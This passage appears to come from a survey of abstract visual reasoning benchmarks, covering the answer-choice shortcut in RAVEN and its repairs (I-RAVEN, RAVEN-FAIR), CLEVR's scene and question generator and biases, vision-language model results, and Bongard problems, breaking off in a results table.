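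The same set of eight pictures could have been generated starting from any one of them. If all the values were equally likely beforehand, the set would contain no information about which choice is right. In practice, some values may be more likely than others (a sum tends to be larger than the numbers added), which could leave a faint clue.

Hu and colleagues also made the distractors match the correct answer in whether the objects within each panel look alike, because a network might otherwise have ruled some out from that difference alone.

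### Scores before and after the repair

The table gives test scores in percent, as reported by Hu and colleagues and by Małkiński and Mańdziuk.

| Network | Input | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Choices only | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| CoPINet | Choices only | 94.2 | 14.2 |
| ResNet | Whole puzzle | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| LEN | Whole puzzle | 72.9 | 41.4 |
| CoPINet | Whole puzzle | 91.4 | 46.1 |
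| WReN | Whole puzzle | 14.7 | 23.8 |
| SRAN | Whole puzzle | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| SCL | Whole puzzle | 91.6 | 95.0 |

Models that saw only the answer choices fell to about chance, so the repair worked. CoPINet's score fell by half even when it saw the whole puzzle. On the original RAVEN, both ResNet and CoPINet had scored higher with the answer choices alone than with the grid included, presumably because the eight extra images made the shortcut harder to learn.

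CoPINet was unusually well suited to exploiting the shortcut. One of its components subtracts what the eight choices have in common to bring out their differences, and in RAVEN the right answer is the choice that shares the most with the others. When Benny and colleagues removed this component, CoPINet's score on the original RAVEN dropped from 91.4% to 18.4%.

The last three networks in the table score each choice separately, so they can't count values across the choices, and none of them lost accuracy. SRAN, the network Hu and colleagues designed, first extracts a rule from the two complete rows and then checks whether the bottom row fits it. Let R be a network that takes two rows and produces a vector representing the rule they share. The score of choice k is

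sₖ = R(row 1, row 2) · ½ [ R(row 1, row 3ₖ) + R(row 2, row 3ₖ) ],

where row 3ₖ is the bottom row completed with choice k, and the dot stands for the inner product, which is larger when two vectors are more alike. SRAN picks the choice with the highest score. (It does the same for columns if the rules might run that way.) Its accuracy on I-RAVEN ranged from 78.2% in the Center layout to 42.4% in 3×3Grid, where each panel can hold nine objects.

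WReN and SCL did better on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN, and one likely reason is that partial reasoning helps more with I-RAVEN's answer choices. A solver who knows only the colour rule can discard two of the eight choices in the RAVEN example but four of the eight in I-RAVEN. I-RAVEN's choices also differ in only three attributes, so even if a puzzle has eight rules, a solver can see from the choices which three matter and ignore the other five.

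The repair therefore removed a shortcut, but it also made the puzzles a little easier to solve without one. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable. This applies to VLMs too, since a model that gets the whole puzzle in one image can compare all the answer choices.

### A second repair, and why random distractors fail

Benny and colleagues show how hard it is to write good distractors by asking when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man was published. The answer is August 1789, in France. If the other options are "Albert Einstein" and "55%", no knowledge is needed. If they are random dates and countries, it is enough to know that it was France. If each wrong option changes one detail of the answer, then August, 1789 and France are each the most common choice, and the answer can be found without reading the question, as in RAVEN.

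In a version of RAVEN with distractors drawn at random from the same layout, a context-blind ResNet scored only 13.1%, so the choices alone revealed almost nothing about the answer. But a ResNet that saw the grid and scored the choices one at a time got 82.9%, and 94.4% when the distractors came from all the layouts. The same design scored 40.4% on the original RAVEN. Random distractors pass the context-blind test but still make a poor puzzle, because most of them are obviously wrong.

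Their own corrected version, RAVEN-FAIR, falls between these extremes. Its generator starts with the right answer, picks any choice already in the set, changes one attribute, and adds the result unless it also solves the puzzle. It repeats this until there are eight choices. Because many distractors are altered copies of other distractors, the right answer is no longer always the choice most similar to the rest.

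The context-blind ResNet's score fell from 80.2% to 17.2%, which is still above chance. Yang and Kunda explain that the right answer may have few close neighbours in any single puzzle, but over many puzzles a solver who always picks the choice with the most neighbours will do better than chance. The right answer is in the set from the beginning, so it has the most chances to be copied. If every existing choice is equally likely to be copied at each step, the right answer ends up with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7 ≈ 2.6 direct links on average, while a distractor has about 1.6.

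Distractors must resemble the right answer to be tempting, so Benny and colleagues consider it acceptable if the answer choices reveal a little about which one is correct. I-RAVEN's distractors also resemble the right answer but reveal less. Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN for this reason.

Another remedy is to make networks score each choice separately. MRNet, which Benny and colleagues built, scored 84.0% on the original RAVEN when it scored the choices separately and 96.6% when it could compare them. On RAVEN-FAIR, which repairs the flawed answer sets, the scores were 86.8% and 88.4%. Comparing choices added 12.6 points on RAVEN but only 1.6 on RAVEN-FAIR, so most of the advantage on RAVEN probably came from the shortcut.

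### After the repair

*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) notes that some networks have passed the human average on the repaired puzzles too. SCL, for example, scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN, and extra training methods raised that to 96.8%. It has only about 137,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 44 million for SRAN. SCL splits its description of a panel into groups and applies the same small network to each, which seems to suit puzzles where the same few rules act on several attributes.

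This result is not enough to call SCL superhuman, because the human average of 84.4% was measured with the original answer choices. With those choices, someone who misses one rule may be left with several candidates, but can also find the answer by counting which attribute values are most common. How people would have done on I-RAVEN is unknown. SCL had also trained on 42,000 puzzles with the same seven layouts and four rules. The held-out splits of A-I-RAVEN, described earlier, show how much accuracy a similar network can lose when a familiar attribute follows a rule it didn't follow in training.

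### Predicting the missing panel

A more thorough remedy is to have the solver work out the missing panel before it sees the answer choices, so that it can't infer the answer from them. High scorers on Raven's test tend to work this way.

Some methods predict a description of the missing panel. PrAE, the method in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (2021), uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each attribute value in the eight given panels. From these estimates it calculates how probable each rule is for each attribute, then applies a likely rule to the bottom row to predict the missing values. It uses the answer choices only after making this prediction, when it picks the closest one.

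*Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) does something similar with algebra. It finds the patterns in each of the first two rows, keeps those the rows share, and applies them in reverse to find the missing values. In the example, the colours in the top row fit either a progression or a sum, but those in the middle row fit only a sum, so the method keeps the sum. It sometimes leaves an attribute with several possible values, or none.

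The network in *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition* (2023) learns to predict the panel's properties, and a fixed procedure then matches them to an answer choice. The matching step isn't trained, so it can't pick up a bias from the answer sets in the training data.

### Drawing the missing panel

In *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020) trained a network to draw the missing panel. One part learns to compress panels into short vectors and redraw the panels from those vectors. Another takes the eight given panels and produces a vector for the ninth, which the first part turns into a picture.

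Such a picture is hard to mark because many attributes in PGM follow no rule, so a correct drawing can look quite unlike the official answer. Pekar and colleagues therefore put each drawing among the seven distractors and had existing networks choose. On RAVEN-FAIR, MRNet chose the drawing 60.7% of the time. It chose the official answer 86.8% of the time in its original form and 69.5% of the time when the same system had redrawn it. Much of the shortfall therefore came from poor drawing, and about nine points might reflect poor reasoning.

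An imperfect judge can also accept a wrong drawing, so checks by people are more convincing. Twenty-two participants compared drawings for PGM puzzles with the official answers on only the attribute the rule governed. They judged 70.1% of the drawings correct, compared with 6.4% of randomly chosen answer panels. In a smaller study, three people trained on PGM picked the drawing in 63.3% of puzzles and the redrawn official answer in 72.2%, a gap similar to MRNet's.

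The network drew each panel without seeing the answer choices, but they were used in its training. It learned to make drawings that fit the grid as the right answer did and the distractors did not. Shi, Li and Xue (2024), in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*, point out that a network trained with distractors could learn shortcuts. They train their own model, RAISE, without them.

RAISE represents each panel as several vectors, called latent concepts, which tend to correspond to attributes such as size or colour. It also learns a small set of rules shared by all puzzles. For each concept, it selects one of these rules and applies it to fill in the missing value, then generates a panel from the completed values. Training requires rule labels for some puzzles, from 5% of them in the simplest layouts to all of them in the 2×2 and 3×3 grids.

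To compare RAISE with earlier methods, Shi and colleagues had each one pick from the eight choices. RAISE took the choice nearest to its prediction. They tried three ways of choosing with Pekar and colleagues' network, and it did best when it gave each choice a score and took the highest, rather than the choice most like its drawing. The scores are in percent:

| Method | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
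| Pekar and colleagues' network (best of three ways of choosing) | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| PrAE | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| RAISE | 90.0 | 92.1 |

All three did better on I-RAVEN, as did every other method in the comparison. CoPINet's score had fallen, as expected if it relied on the shortcut and these methods do not. In RAVEN the right answer has distractors close to it in every direction, so a slightly wrong prediction can easily be closer to one of them than to the right answer. This probably also explains why one weak method, LGPP, scored 6.4% on RAVEN, about half of what guessing gives.

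Grid layouts remain difficult. RAISE scored at least 97% on both versions in the four layouts without a grid, but 68.2% on RAVEN's 2×2Grid and 77.7% on its 3×3Grid. PrAE scored 23.2% on 3×3Grid. Shi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to random variation among the objects in a grid, which leaves a model that draws its answers with many possible target pictures. When they removed this variation, RAISE did well on the grid layouts with rule labels for only a fifth of the puzzles.

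RAISE can also fill in one or more missing panels anywhere in the grid, which earlier solvers for RAVEN's rules could not do well. Shi and colleagues replaced the last panel of a finished puzzle with one of the wrong colour, then had RAISE predict each panel from the others. The largest error was in the replaced panel, in the concept that corresponds to colour.

RAISE's accuracy stayed high when Shi and colleagues changed which panels were missing. But RAVEN has answer choices only for the bottom-right panel, so they made new ones, using answers to other puzzles as distractors. Benny and colleagues had found that a plain ResNet reached 82.9% with random distractors from the same layout. RAISE's high scores with the new choices are therefore weaker evidence than its 92.1% on I-RAVEN.

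## Scenes and question programs in CLEVR

CLEVR is a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with English questions such as "How many metal things are left of the green cylinder?" The questions don't come with answer choices, which were the source of RAVEN's flaw. Each question has one of 28 possible answers: yes, no, the numbers 0 to 10, and the names of the sizes, colours, materials and shapes. CLEVR tests composition, the ability to chain simple operations such as finding, counting and comparing. It is not a matrix puzzle, because the solver has no hidden rule to find.

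Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) introduced CLEVR because models could score well on earlier sets of questions about photographs by guessing. If people mostly ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures of snow, a model can answer "snow" without using the picture. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning and also refers to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

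### From scene graph to picture

The generator first samples a scene graph, which lists three to ten objects with their attributes, positions on the ground and spatial relations. Each object has one of three shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder), two sizes (large or small), two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours, giving 96 possible combinations. The spatial relations are left, right, in front and behind.

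In everyday speech, "behind" depends on the viewpoint and the context. CLEVR uses a stricter definition. Let d be the direction the camera faces, projected onto the ground, and let p₁ and p₂ be the positions of two objects. The first object is behind the second if

d · p₁ > d · p₂,

that is, if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, even if it is far off to one side. The other three relations work the same way.

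The program Blender then renders the scene, with small random shifts in the lights and camera. The objects can't intersect, each must be at least partly visible, and their centres must be slightly apart both horizontally and vertically in the picture, so that "left of" is rarely ambiguous. Because the scene graph contains every fact a question could need, researchers can also give a model the graph instead of the picture, which removes errors in perception.

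### From question family to English sentence

Each question belongs to one of 90 question families. A family has one template for a functional program, which is a chain of simple operations, and about four templates for the English wording. The example above could come from this pair:

- Program: count(filter(MATERIAL, relate(left, unique(filter(SHAPE, filter(COLOUR, scene))))))
- Text: "How many MATERIAL things are left of the COLOUR SHAPE?"

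The generator fills the slots in both templates with the same values, here metal, green and cylinder. It can also leave a slot blank, which drops that filter from the program. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings for each family and paid crowd workers to rephrase them. Synonyms add more variety, so a metal sphere may also be called a "shiny ball".

The program in CLEVR serves the same purpose as the list of triples in PGM. It gives the right answer automatically and records which operations the question needs, so researchers can see where a model fails.

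### One question, step by step

Take a scene with five objects, listed from left to right:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | red | metal | cube |
| 2 | small | green | rubber | sphere |
| 3 | small | yellow | metal | sphere |
| 4 | large | green | metal | cylinder |
| 5 | small | blue | metal | cylinder |

To answer "How many metal things are left of the green cylinder?", the program runs from the innermost function outwards:

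| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| scene | Starts with every object | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| filter green | Keeps the green objects | 2, 4 |
| filter cylinder | Keeps the cylinders among them | 4 |
| unique | Checks that exactly one object is left | 4 |
| relate left | Finds everything to the left of it | 1, 2, 3 |
| filter metal | Keeps the metal objects | 1, 3 |
| count | Counts them | 2 |

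This program has seven functions, and the longest in CLEVR have about 20. Other functions look up an attribute ("What colour is…?"), find objects that share one ("the same size as the red cube"), or compare two attributes or two numbers. A program can also branch. To find objects left of the cube and in front of the sphere, it computes the two sets separately and keeps the objects in both.

### Limiting what a model can guess

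Many ways of filling a template produce ill-posed or degenerate questions, which the generator has to avoid. In the scene above, "How many metal things are left of the cylinder?" is ill-posed because there are two cylinders, so the check for a unique object fails. "What colour is the cube left of the green cylinder?" has a clear answer but is degenerate, because the scene has only one cube and a solver can ignore the cylinder.

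Trying every combination would take too long. Suppose a template leaves open the size, colour, material and shape of two objects, and the relation between them. Since each attribute can also stay blank, there are 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 ways to describe each object, and 324 × 4 × 324 = 419,904 versions of the question. Some templates have up to 19 slots. The generator therefore fills one slot at a time in a depth-first search, checking the scene graph as it goes. Nothing in the scene above is purple, so if the generator tries "purple" for an object, it can abandon every version that begins that way.

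The generator then uses rejection sampling to balance the answers within each question family, discarding some questions whose answers are too common until the answers are about equally frequent. Otherwise, if "yes" were right for 80% of the questions in a family, a model could learn to recognise the family's wording and always answer "yes".

CLEVR has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct. Training uses 70,000 of the images, and validation and testing use 15,000 each. About 17,000 test questions also occur in training, but with different images.

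To find out how much a model could still guess, Johnson and colleagues trained one on the questions alone. This model is CLEVR's counterpart to the context-blind models for matrix puzzles. It did no better than chance on questions about an object's size, colour, material or shape. It did better on the other types, scoring about 61% on whether something exists, where guessing gives 50%. They suspect that it used the length of the description as a clue, since a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so longer questions more often have the answer "no". Balancing within families doesn't remove this clue, because questions in the same family can have different numbers of filters.

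Counting questions were harder to balance, since a scene with a handful of objects rarely allows a question whose answer is nine. The question-only model got 42% of counting questions right, although there are 11 possible answers. CLEVR therefore limits guessing very well for attributes but less well for numbers.

### The first scores

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, list the original results by type of question, in percent:

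| Solver | Overall | Name an attribute | Compare attributes | Exist | Count | Compare numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 41.8 | 36.0 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 34.6 | 51.0 |
| Question only | 46.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 41.7 | 69.8 |
| Question and image | 52.3 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 43.7 | 67.1 |
| Question and image, with attention | 68.5 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
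| People | 92.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 |

The human figures come from majority votes among three crowd workers on each of 5,500 test questions. "Attention" here means the network gives more weight to the parts of the image that seem relevant to the question.

The network with attention was good at naming an object's attributes but no better than chance at judging whether two objects shared one. Johnson and colleagues inferred that it lacked the short-term memory to hold one object's attributes while examining another. That now looks too strong, because much of the apparent lack of memory was due to training. When Santoro and colleagues rebuilt the same design with better settings and trained all its parts together, it got 75.4% on comparing attributes and 76.6% overall.

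The attention network was also less accurate on branching questions. Its accuracy at naming attributes was 92% when the question had two spatial relations in a single chain, and 74% when it had one relation on each of two branches.

### Long questions that need little reasoning

Accuracy on questions about attributes hardly changed with the length of the program. Many long questions have short equivalents.

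If the green cylinder in the example were rubber, the answer to "How many metal things are left of the green cylinder?" would still be 2. But a solver could get the same answer by counting the metal things that have anything to their right, which takes four functions instead of seven. Johnson and colleagues cut functions from each program, ran what was left on the scene graph, and called the shortest version that gave the right answer the "effective question". Every model they tested made more errors as the effective question got longer.

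Spatial relations offer another shortcut. If the front half of a picture contains only one purple cube, a solver can find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" without finding the sphere. To detect such cases, Johnson and colleagues changed the relations in each program, so that "in front of the sphere" became "in the front half of the image", and excluded questions whose answers stayed the same. On the remaining questions, the attention network did much worse at naming attributes. No model beat the question-only network at counting, and none beat always giving the most common answer to questions about existence. The networks seem to have learned where objects tend to be in the image rather than how they are positioned relative to each other.

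A correct answer to a long CLEVR question is therefore weak evidence that a model carried out every step. Few later reports of CLEVR accuracy distinguish a question's actual length from its effective length, although the scene graphs make this distinction possible.

### Swapping the colours

Johnson and colleagues also made a version called CoGenT, the Compositional Generalization Test. Like PGM's held-out regimes, it tests combinations that are absent from training. It has two conditions:

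| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan | all eight colours |
| Condition B | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow | all eight colours |

The training images in condition A include every colour and every shape, but no red cubes. On the colours of cubes and cylinders, the attention network got 85% right in condition A and 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognise the colours. It had learned to associate certain colours with certain shapes, and often answered from that association instead of the picture. It didn't always do this, since a network that only gave cubes their training colours would have scored zero on cubes in condition B. Accuracy on questions about material fell less, from 90% to 81%.

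### How trained networks solved CLEVR

Several networks passed the human average in 2017. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017), by much the same team as before, describes a system of two networks. The first translates the question into a functional program. The second has a small module for each function, and it assembles the modules in the program's order and runs them on the image. The system scored 96.9% when trained on the correct programs for all the questions, and 95.4% when trained on only 18,000 programs, about 4% of the distinct programs in CLEVR.

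Santoro and colleagues got 95.5% without any programs. Their Relation Network compares parts of the image in pairs and adds up the results, as WReN later did with panels, but each comparison also takes the question into account. The parts are cells in a grid laid over the image, each labeled with its location. When the Relation Network got a list of the objects with their exact attributes and positions instead of an image, it scored 96.4%, less than a point higher, so on average vision was no longer the main obstacle. Many of its errors with images involved partly hidden objects or very close positions.

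A third method is simpler still. *FiLM* (2017) describes a network that uses the question to adjust how it processes the image. For each set of image features F, it computes

F′ = γF + β,

where the scale γ and the shift β depend on the question. By setting γ close to zero, for example, the network can suppress features that don't matter for the question. This cut the best error rate without extra supervision from 4.5% to 2.3%.

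All three methods are "superhuman" on CLEVR, where people score 92.6%. But the questions are long and oddly worded, and people did worst (79%) at deciding whether two sets have the same number of objects, where it is easy to miscount. Their mistakes probably come more from impatience than from a limit on human reasoning.

### What the trained networks had not learned

Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, compare how such systems do on CoGenT after training only on condition A. The scores are in percent:

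| System | Condition A | Condition B | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 19.5 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | 35.9 |
| MDETR | 99.8 | 76.7 | 23.1 |
| LXMERT | 99.1 | 86.7 | 12.4 |
| DEAL | 99.2 | 88.2 | 10.9 |

NS-VQA, which turns the image into a description of the scene and then runs a program on it, has the biggest drop. Changing the colours should not make the program fail, so most of the errors presumably come from the description. For example, the system might mistake a red cube for a cylinder because all the red, flat-topped things it has seen were cylinders.

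DEAL, Du and colleagues' own system, alters the features of individual concepts, such as a colour, during training and has to change its answer accordingly. Without this and a related technique for keeping concepts separate, the same network scored 84.3% in condition B, so the two together added about four points. Du and colleagues stress that DEAL learns only from the answers, without programs or extensive pre-training. But it uses an object detector and a language model that others had already trained, so it differs less from its rivals than they suggest.

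The program-writing system of Johnson and colleagues fell from 96.6% to 73.7% on the same test. Further training on 30,000 questions from condition B raised its score there to 92.7% but lowered its score in condition A to 76.1%.

When trained only on questions with short programs, the system scored 95.9% on other short questions and 55.3% on long ones, where the simpler attention network scored 64.3%. Its programs for the long questions often referred to the right objects but ended too early. This is a serious failure because the system was designed to build long programs out of familiar parts.

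When Johnson and colleagues released CLEVR, they warned that accuracy on it "is not an end goal in itself". A system built by hand around CLEVR's few shapes and operations, they explained, might score well without working on real images. They wanted researchers to use CLEVR together with other collections. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024) likewise point out that models can overfit to such simple pictures. They also describe GQA, which applies scene graphs and functional programs to 113,000 real photographs.

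### Vision-language models on CLEVR

The models above all trained on CLEVR's own questions. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, tested three general VLMs zero-shot and compared them with two trained systems, LEFT and NeSyCoCo, that turn questions into logical programs. They also used CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions that crowd workers wrote about CLEVR pictures. The workers had to think of questions that would be hard for a smart robot, and they were free to use any wording. The scores are in percent:

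| System | Trained on CLEVR | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyCoCo | yes | 99.7 | 56.1 |
| LEFT | yes | 99.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | no | 93.6 | 84.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | no | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | no | 85.0 | 80.0 |

The trained systems score higher on CLEVR itself, but their accuracy drops by more than 40 points when people phrase the questions, while the VLMs' accuracy drops by 4 to 10. Any of the VLMs would therefore be a better choice for answering people's own questions about these pictures, which illustrates the warning about CLEVR accuracy. Part of the trained systems' difficulty is with language. In a separate check, the language model that writes LEFT's programs produced a runnable program for only about 64% of questions.

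The VLMs' weaknesses also differ from those of the 2016 networks. InternVL2.5 got 98.6% on questions that compare attributes, where the attention network had performed at chance. Its weakest question type was counting, at 74.6%, compared with 86.7% for humans.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi's own system, NePTune, tries to help by giving the VLM only simple questions. A language model turns the original question into a Python program, and an object detector draws boxes around the objects. The VLM then answers questions such as "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?" For each one, NePTune calculates a score from the VLM's preference for "Yes" over "No":

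s = e^(Yes) / ( e^(Yes) + e^(No) ),

where "Yes" and "No" in the exponents stand for the raw values the model gives to those words. The program combines the scores without first rounding them to true or false. It takes the lower of two scores for "and", the highest score in the scene for "there is", and the sum of the scores for a count. One doubtful object therefore doesn't derail the whole chain.

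When NePTune used InternVL2.5, the counting score rose from 74.6% to 87.1%, but the overall score rose by only 2.4 points. When it used Qwen2-VL, the overall score fell by 11 points. Qwen2-VL was also the weakest of the three models at the simple questions, so breaking a problem into steps seems to help only if the model gets the individual steps right.

### Harder tasks in the same scenes

Kamali and Kordjamshidi then gave the models three extensions of CLEVR. In CLEVR-Ref, the model has to find the object that fits a description. CLEVR-Puzzles contains visual puzzles, and CLEVR-RPM contains problems in the style of Raven's matrices.

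| System | CLEVR-Ref | CLEVR-Puzzles | CLEVR-RPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21 | 43 | 53 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27 | 52 | 47 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 4 | 47 | 49 |
| NePTune with InternVL2.5 | 91 | 60 | 80 |
| NePTune with InternVL2.5 and correct programs | 99 | 65 | 99 |

The VLMs' scores on the puzzles and matrices are all close to 50%, which is what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. On CLEVR-Ref, InternVL2.5 found the right object 27% of the time, even though it did very well on simple yes-or-no questions about the attributes and relations of objects in CLEVR scenes. Kamali and Kordjamshidi attribute the low scores to difficulty with composition, and NePTune's much higher scores support this explanation. Some of the gap on CLEVR-Ref may arise because a VLM working alone has to locate the object in the image, while NePTune only has to pick one of the boxes its detector has drawn.

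In the last row, where NePTune has correct programs, it is almost perfect on the matrices, so its errors there come mainly from writing the program. On the puzzles, correct programs add only five points, so most of the errors there must come from something else, perhaps the VLM's judgements or how the scores combine.

The VLMs are small open models that were already old by 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. CLEVR has also been public for so long that its questions may be in the models' training data. Kamali and Kordjamshidi caution that this makes zero-shot scores on popular benchmarks less reliable. This concern applies most to the plain CLEVR scores above 90%.

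A VLM trained on this kind of task can still do much worse when the objects change. In *Reason-RFT* (2025), a small version of Qwen2-VL was trained on CLEVR-Math, a set of arithmetic questions about CLEVR scenes, and averaged about 82% on new questions from that set. It averaged about 37% on Super-CLEVR, which has vehicles instead of blocks. A version trained on written-out reasoning averaged 74% on CLEVR-Math and 43% on Super-CLEVR.

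### CLEVR as a research tool

In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) survey tests for models that combine images and text, and class CLEVR as a diagnostic test for shortcuts and dataset bias. They also argue that high scores on older benchmarks often hide basic weaknesses. Trained systems have scored above 99% on CLEVR, but its generator is still useful because it can produce any number of new scenes with known answers.

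*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) adds new colours and shapes to CLEVR's rendering program, along with diagonal relations such as "front-left". It uses the resulting scenes to study how learning language, learning to interpret images and learning to draw them affect one another. In that setting, more language training improved both interpreting and drawing images.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, wrote new questions from CLEVR's scene graphs and kept the 462 whose answers they had verified. They then damaged the pictures or reworded the questions, and recorded how often a right answer became wrong. Scattering black and white dots over the picture changed 40.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to questions about attributes from right to wrong, so some of its success on CLEVR depends on clean pictures.

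In another experiment, they edited questions so that several objects fitted a description that should fit only one. CLEVR's generator was designed to avoid such ill-posed questions. They measured uncertainty by how much a model's answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 4 12B, the share of questions on which uncertainty rose was 28 percentage points higher after these edits than after edits that left the answer unchanged.

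## The limited variety of generated puzzles and attempts to widen it

PGM's neutral regime has 1.42 million puzzles and CLEVR has almost a million questions, but both collections rest on a small stock of ideas. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues list every rule that PGM can apply to each attribute:

| Attribute | Rules that can apply | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Size of shapes | All five | 5 |
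| Colour of shapes | All five | 5 |
| Type of shapes | All five | 5 |
| Position of shapes | XOR, OR, AND | 3 |
| Number of shapes | Progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Colour of lines | All five | 5 |
| Type of lines | All except progression | 4 |

That makes 29 triples. The 1.2 million training puzzles have 1.37 triples each on average, so if all the triples are equally common, each appears about 57,000 times. RAVEN has four rules, seven layouts and five shapes. CLEVR has 96 kinds of object and 90 question families, with about 11,000 questions per family.

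These counts don't include combinations, such as the 400 workable pairs that PGM's triples form. But a new combination doesn't introduce a new relation, though it can make a puzzle harder, and trained networks such as PoNG are now very good at combining familiar rules.

### Why more puzzles do not add more kinds

A large test set measures accuracy very precisely, but only on the kinds of puzzle it contains. Suppose a collection has K kinds of puzzle and n puzzles of each kind, and a researcher wants to know how well a model handles such kinds in general. The variance of the model's average score is then

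σ²_kinds / K + σ²_puzzles / (K n),

where σ²_kinds measures how much accuracy varies from one kind to another, and σ²_puzzles how much results vary among puzzles of the same kind. A generator can make n as large as anyone likes. This shrinks the second term to almost nothing and leaves the first term as it was.

The first term can be large. WReN's accuracy differed by more than 50 points between rules about the number of shapes and rules about their size. If accuracy varied between kinds with a standard deviation of 20 points, 29 kinds would leave an uncertainty of 20/√29, or about 3.7 points, however many puzzles the generator made. The random error from PGM's 200,000 test puzzles is only about 0.1 points. The 3.7 figure is probably too low, because the formula treats the 29 triples as a random sample of all possible kinds, but they come from one catalogue. A PGM score doesn't indicate how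 well a model would handle rotation or symmetry, which PGM's rules don't cover.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the world of their model, WReN, "was highly constrained". People bring everyday experience to an unfamiliar test, whereas WReN only had to transfer what it had learned between sets of very similar puzzles.

### What narrow generators are good for

The main advantage of a generator is control, which made PGM's held-out regimes possible. Johnson and colleagues say that a CLEVR picture contains all the information its questions need, so common sense can't help. They also say that its simple shapes make recognition easier and put the emphasis on reasoning.

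Generators also produce exact labels with almost no effort. Johnson and colleagues contrast this with the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding whose first phase had only 60 questions, all written by hand. A generator can also make new puzzles whenever the old ones may have leaked into training data, although a model may still have learned the templates.

These advantages come from knowing the rules rather than from using simple shapes. Barrett and colleagues suggest that one could train a model to recognise black horses and then test it on white ones. But someone would have to label the horses, and adding variety tends to reduce control somewhat.

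*A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) classifies tasks by five properties that could be varied: the shapes in their panels, their hidden rules, what the solver has to do, the mental function involved and the challenge they pose. Generating more PGM puzzles changes none of these properties.

### Bongard problems

Mikhail Bongard, a Russian computer scientist, devised a hundred puzzles, each with six pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver has to state a rule that separates the two sides, and there is no grid or set of answer choices. Problem 11 has elongated shapes on one side and compact ones on the other. In problem 19, the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one.

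Bongard problems get their variety from their concepts. A matrix puzzle combines a few attributes the solver already knows, such as size and colour, while a Bongard problem may depend on a feature the solver has never had to notice before, such as the neck. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) describe this as defining new perceptual building blocks for each problem in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*.

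On Bongard problems 2 to 100, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 and GPT-4o solved 24, while people in an earlier study had solved 47 on average. Both models did better in a system where the VLM proposes 12 rules and tries to write programs that sort the pictures by each rule. For "elongated", a program might measure how round each shape is, and a short search finds the cutoff that best separates the two sides. If no program gets at least 90% of the example pictures right, the VLM judges the pictures directly. With this system, Claude solved 51 and GPT-4o solved 31. However, the prompts included the solutions to three other Bongard problems, and the system could use programs already written for 59 Bongard problems.

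The problems have been public for over 50 years, so the models may have seen the solutions. To check, Langenfeld and colleagues gave Claude the rule and had it sort pictures, then swapped the two sides. Accuracy hardly changed (83.5% before, 83.8% after), and they conclude that memorisation doesn't fully explain the results. But this test supplies the rule, so it can't show whether Claude remembered the rules when it had to find them itself.

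Bongard's format also gives up automatic marking. Several rules may separate the same pictures, so two people had to judge every answer.

### Bongard-LOGO and its successors

A hundred problems are too few to train a network, so Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Bongard-LOGO*, generated 12,000 using drawing commands in the LOGO language. Each command draws a line or an arc and specifies its length, its angle and one of five styles, such as plain or zigzag. The solver only has to decide whether a new picture belongs with the first set, not state the rule.

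In 3,600 free-form problems, the concept is a particular sequence of strokes, and the wrong pictures can differ from the right ones by a single drawing command. Another 4,000 problems use 627 shape categories designed by people, and 4,400 use 25 abstract attributes, such as "convex" or "symmetric". The same feature can matter in one problem and not in another. A zigzag edge is essential to a free-form shape, but a trapezoid with zigzag edges still counts as a trapezoid.

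The scores are in percent, and guessing gives 50%:

| Solver | Free-form | Basic shapes | Abstract attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8–54.3 |
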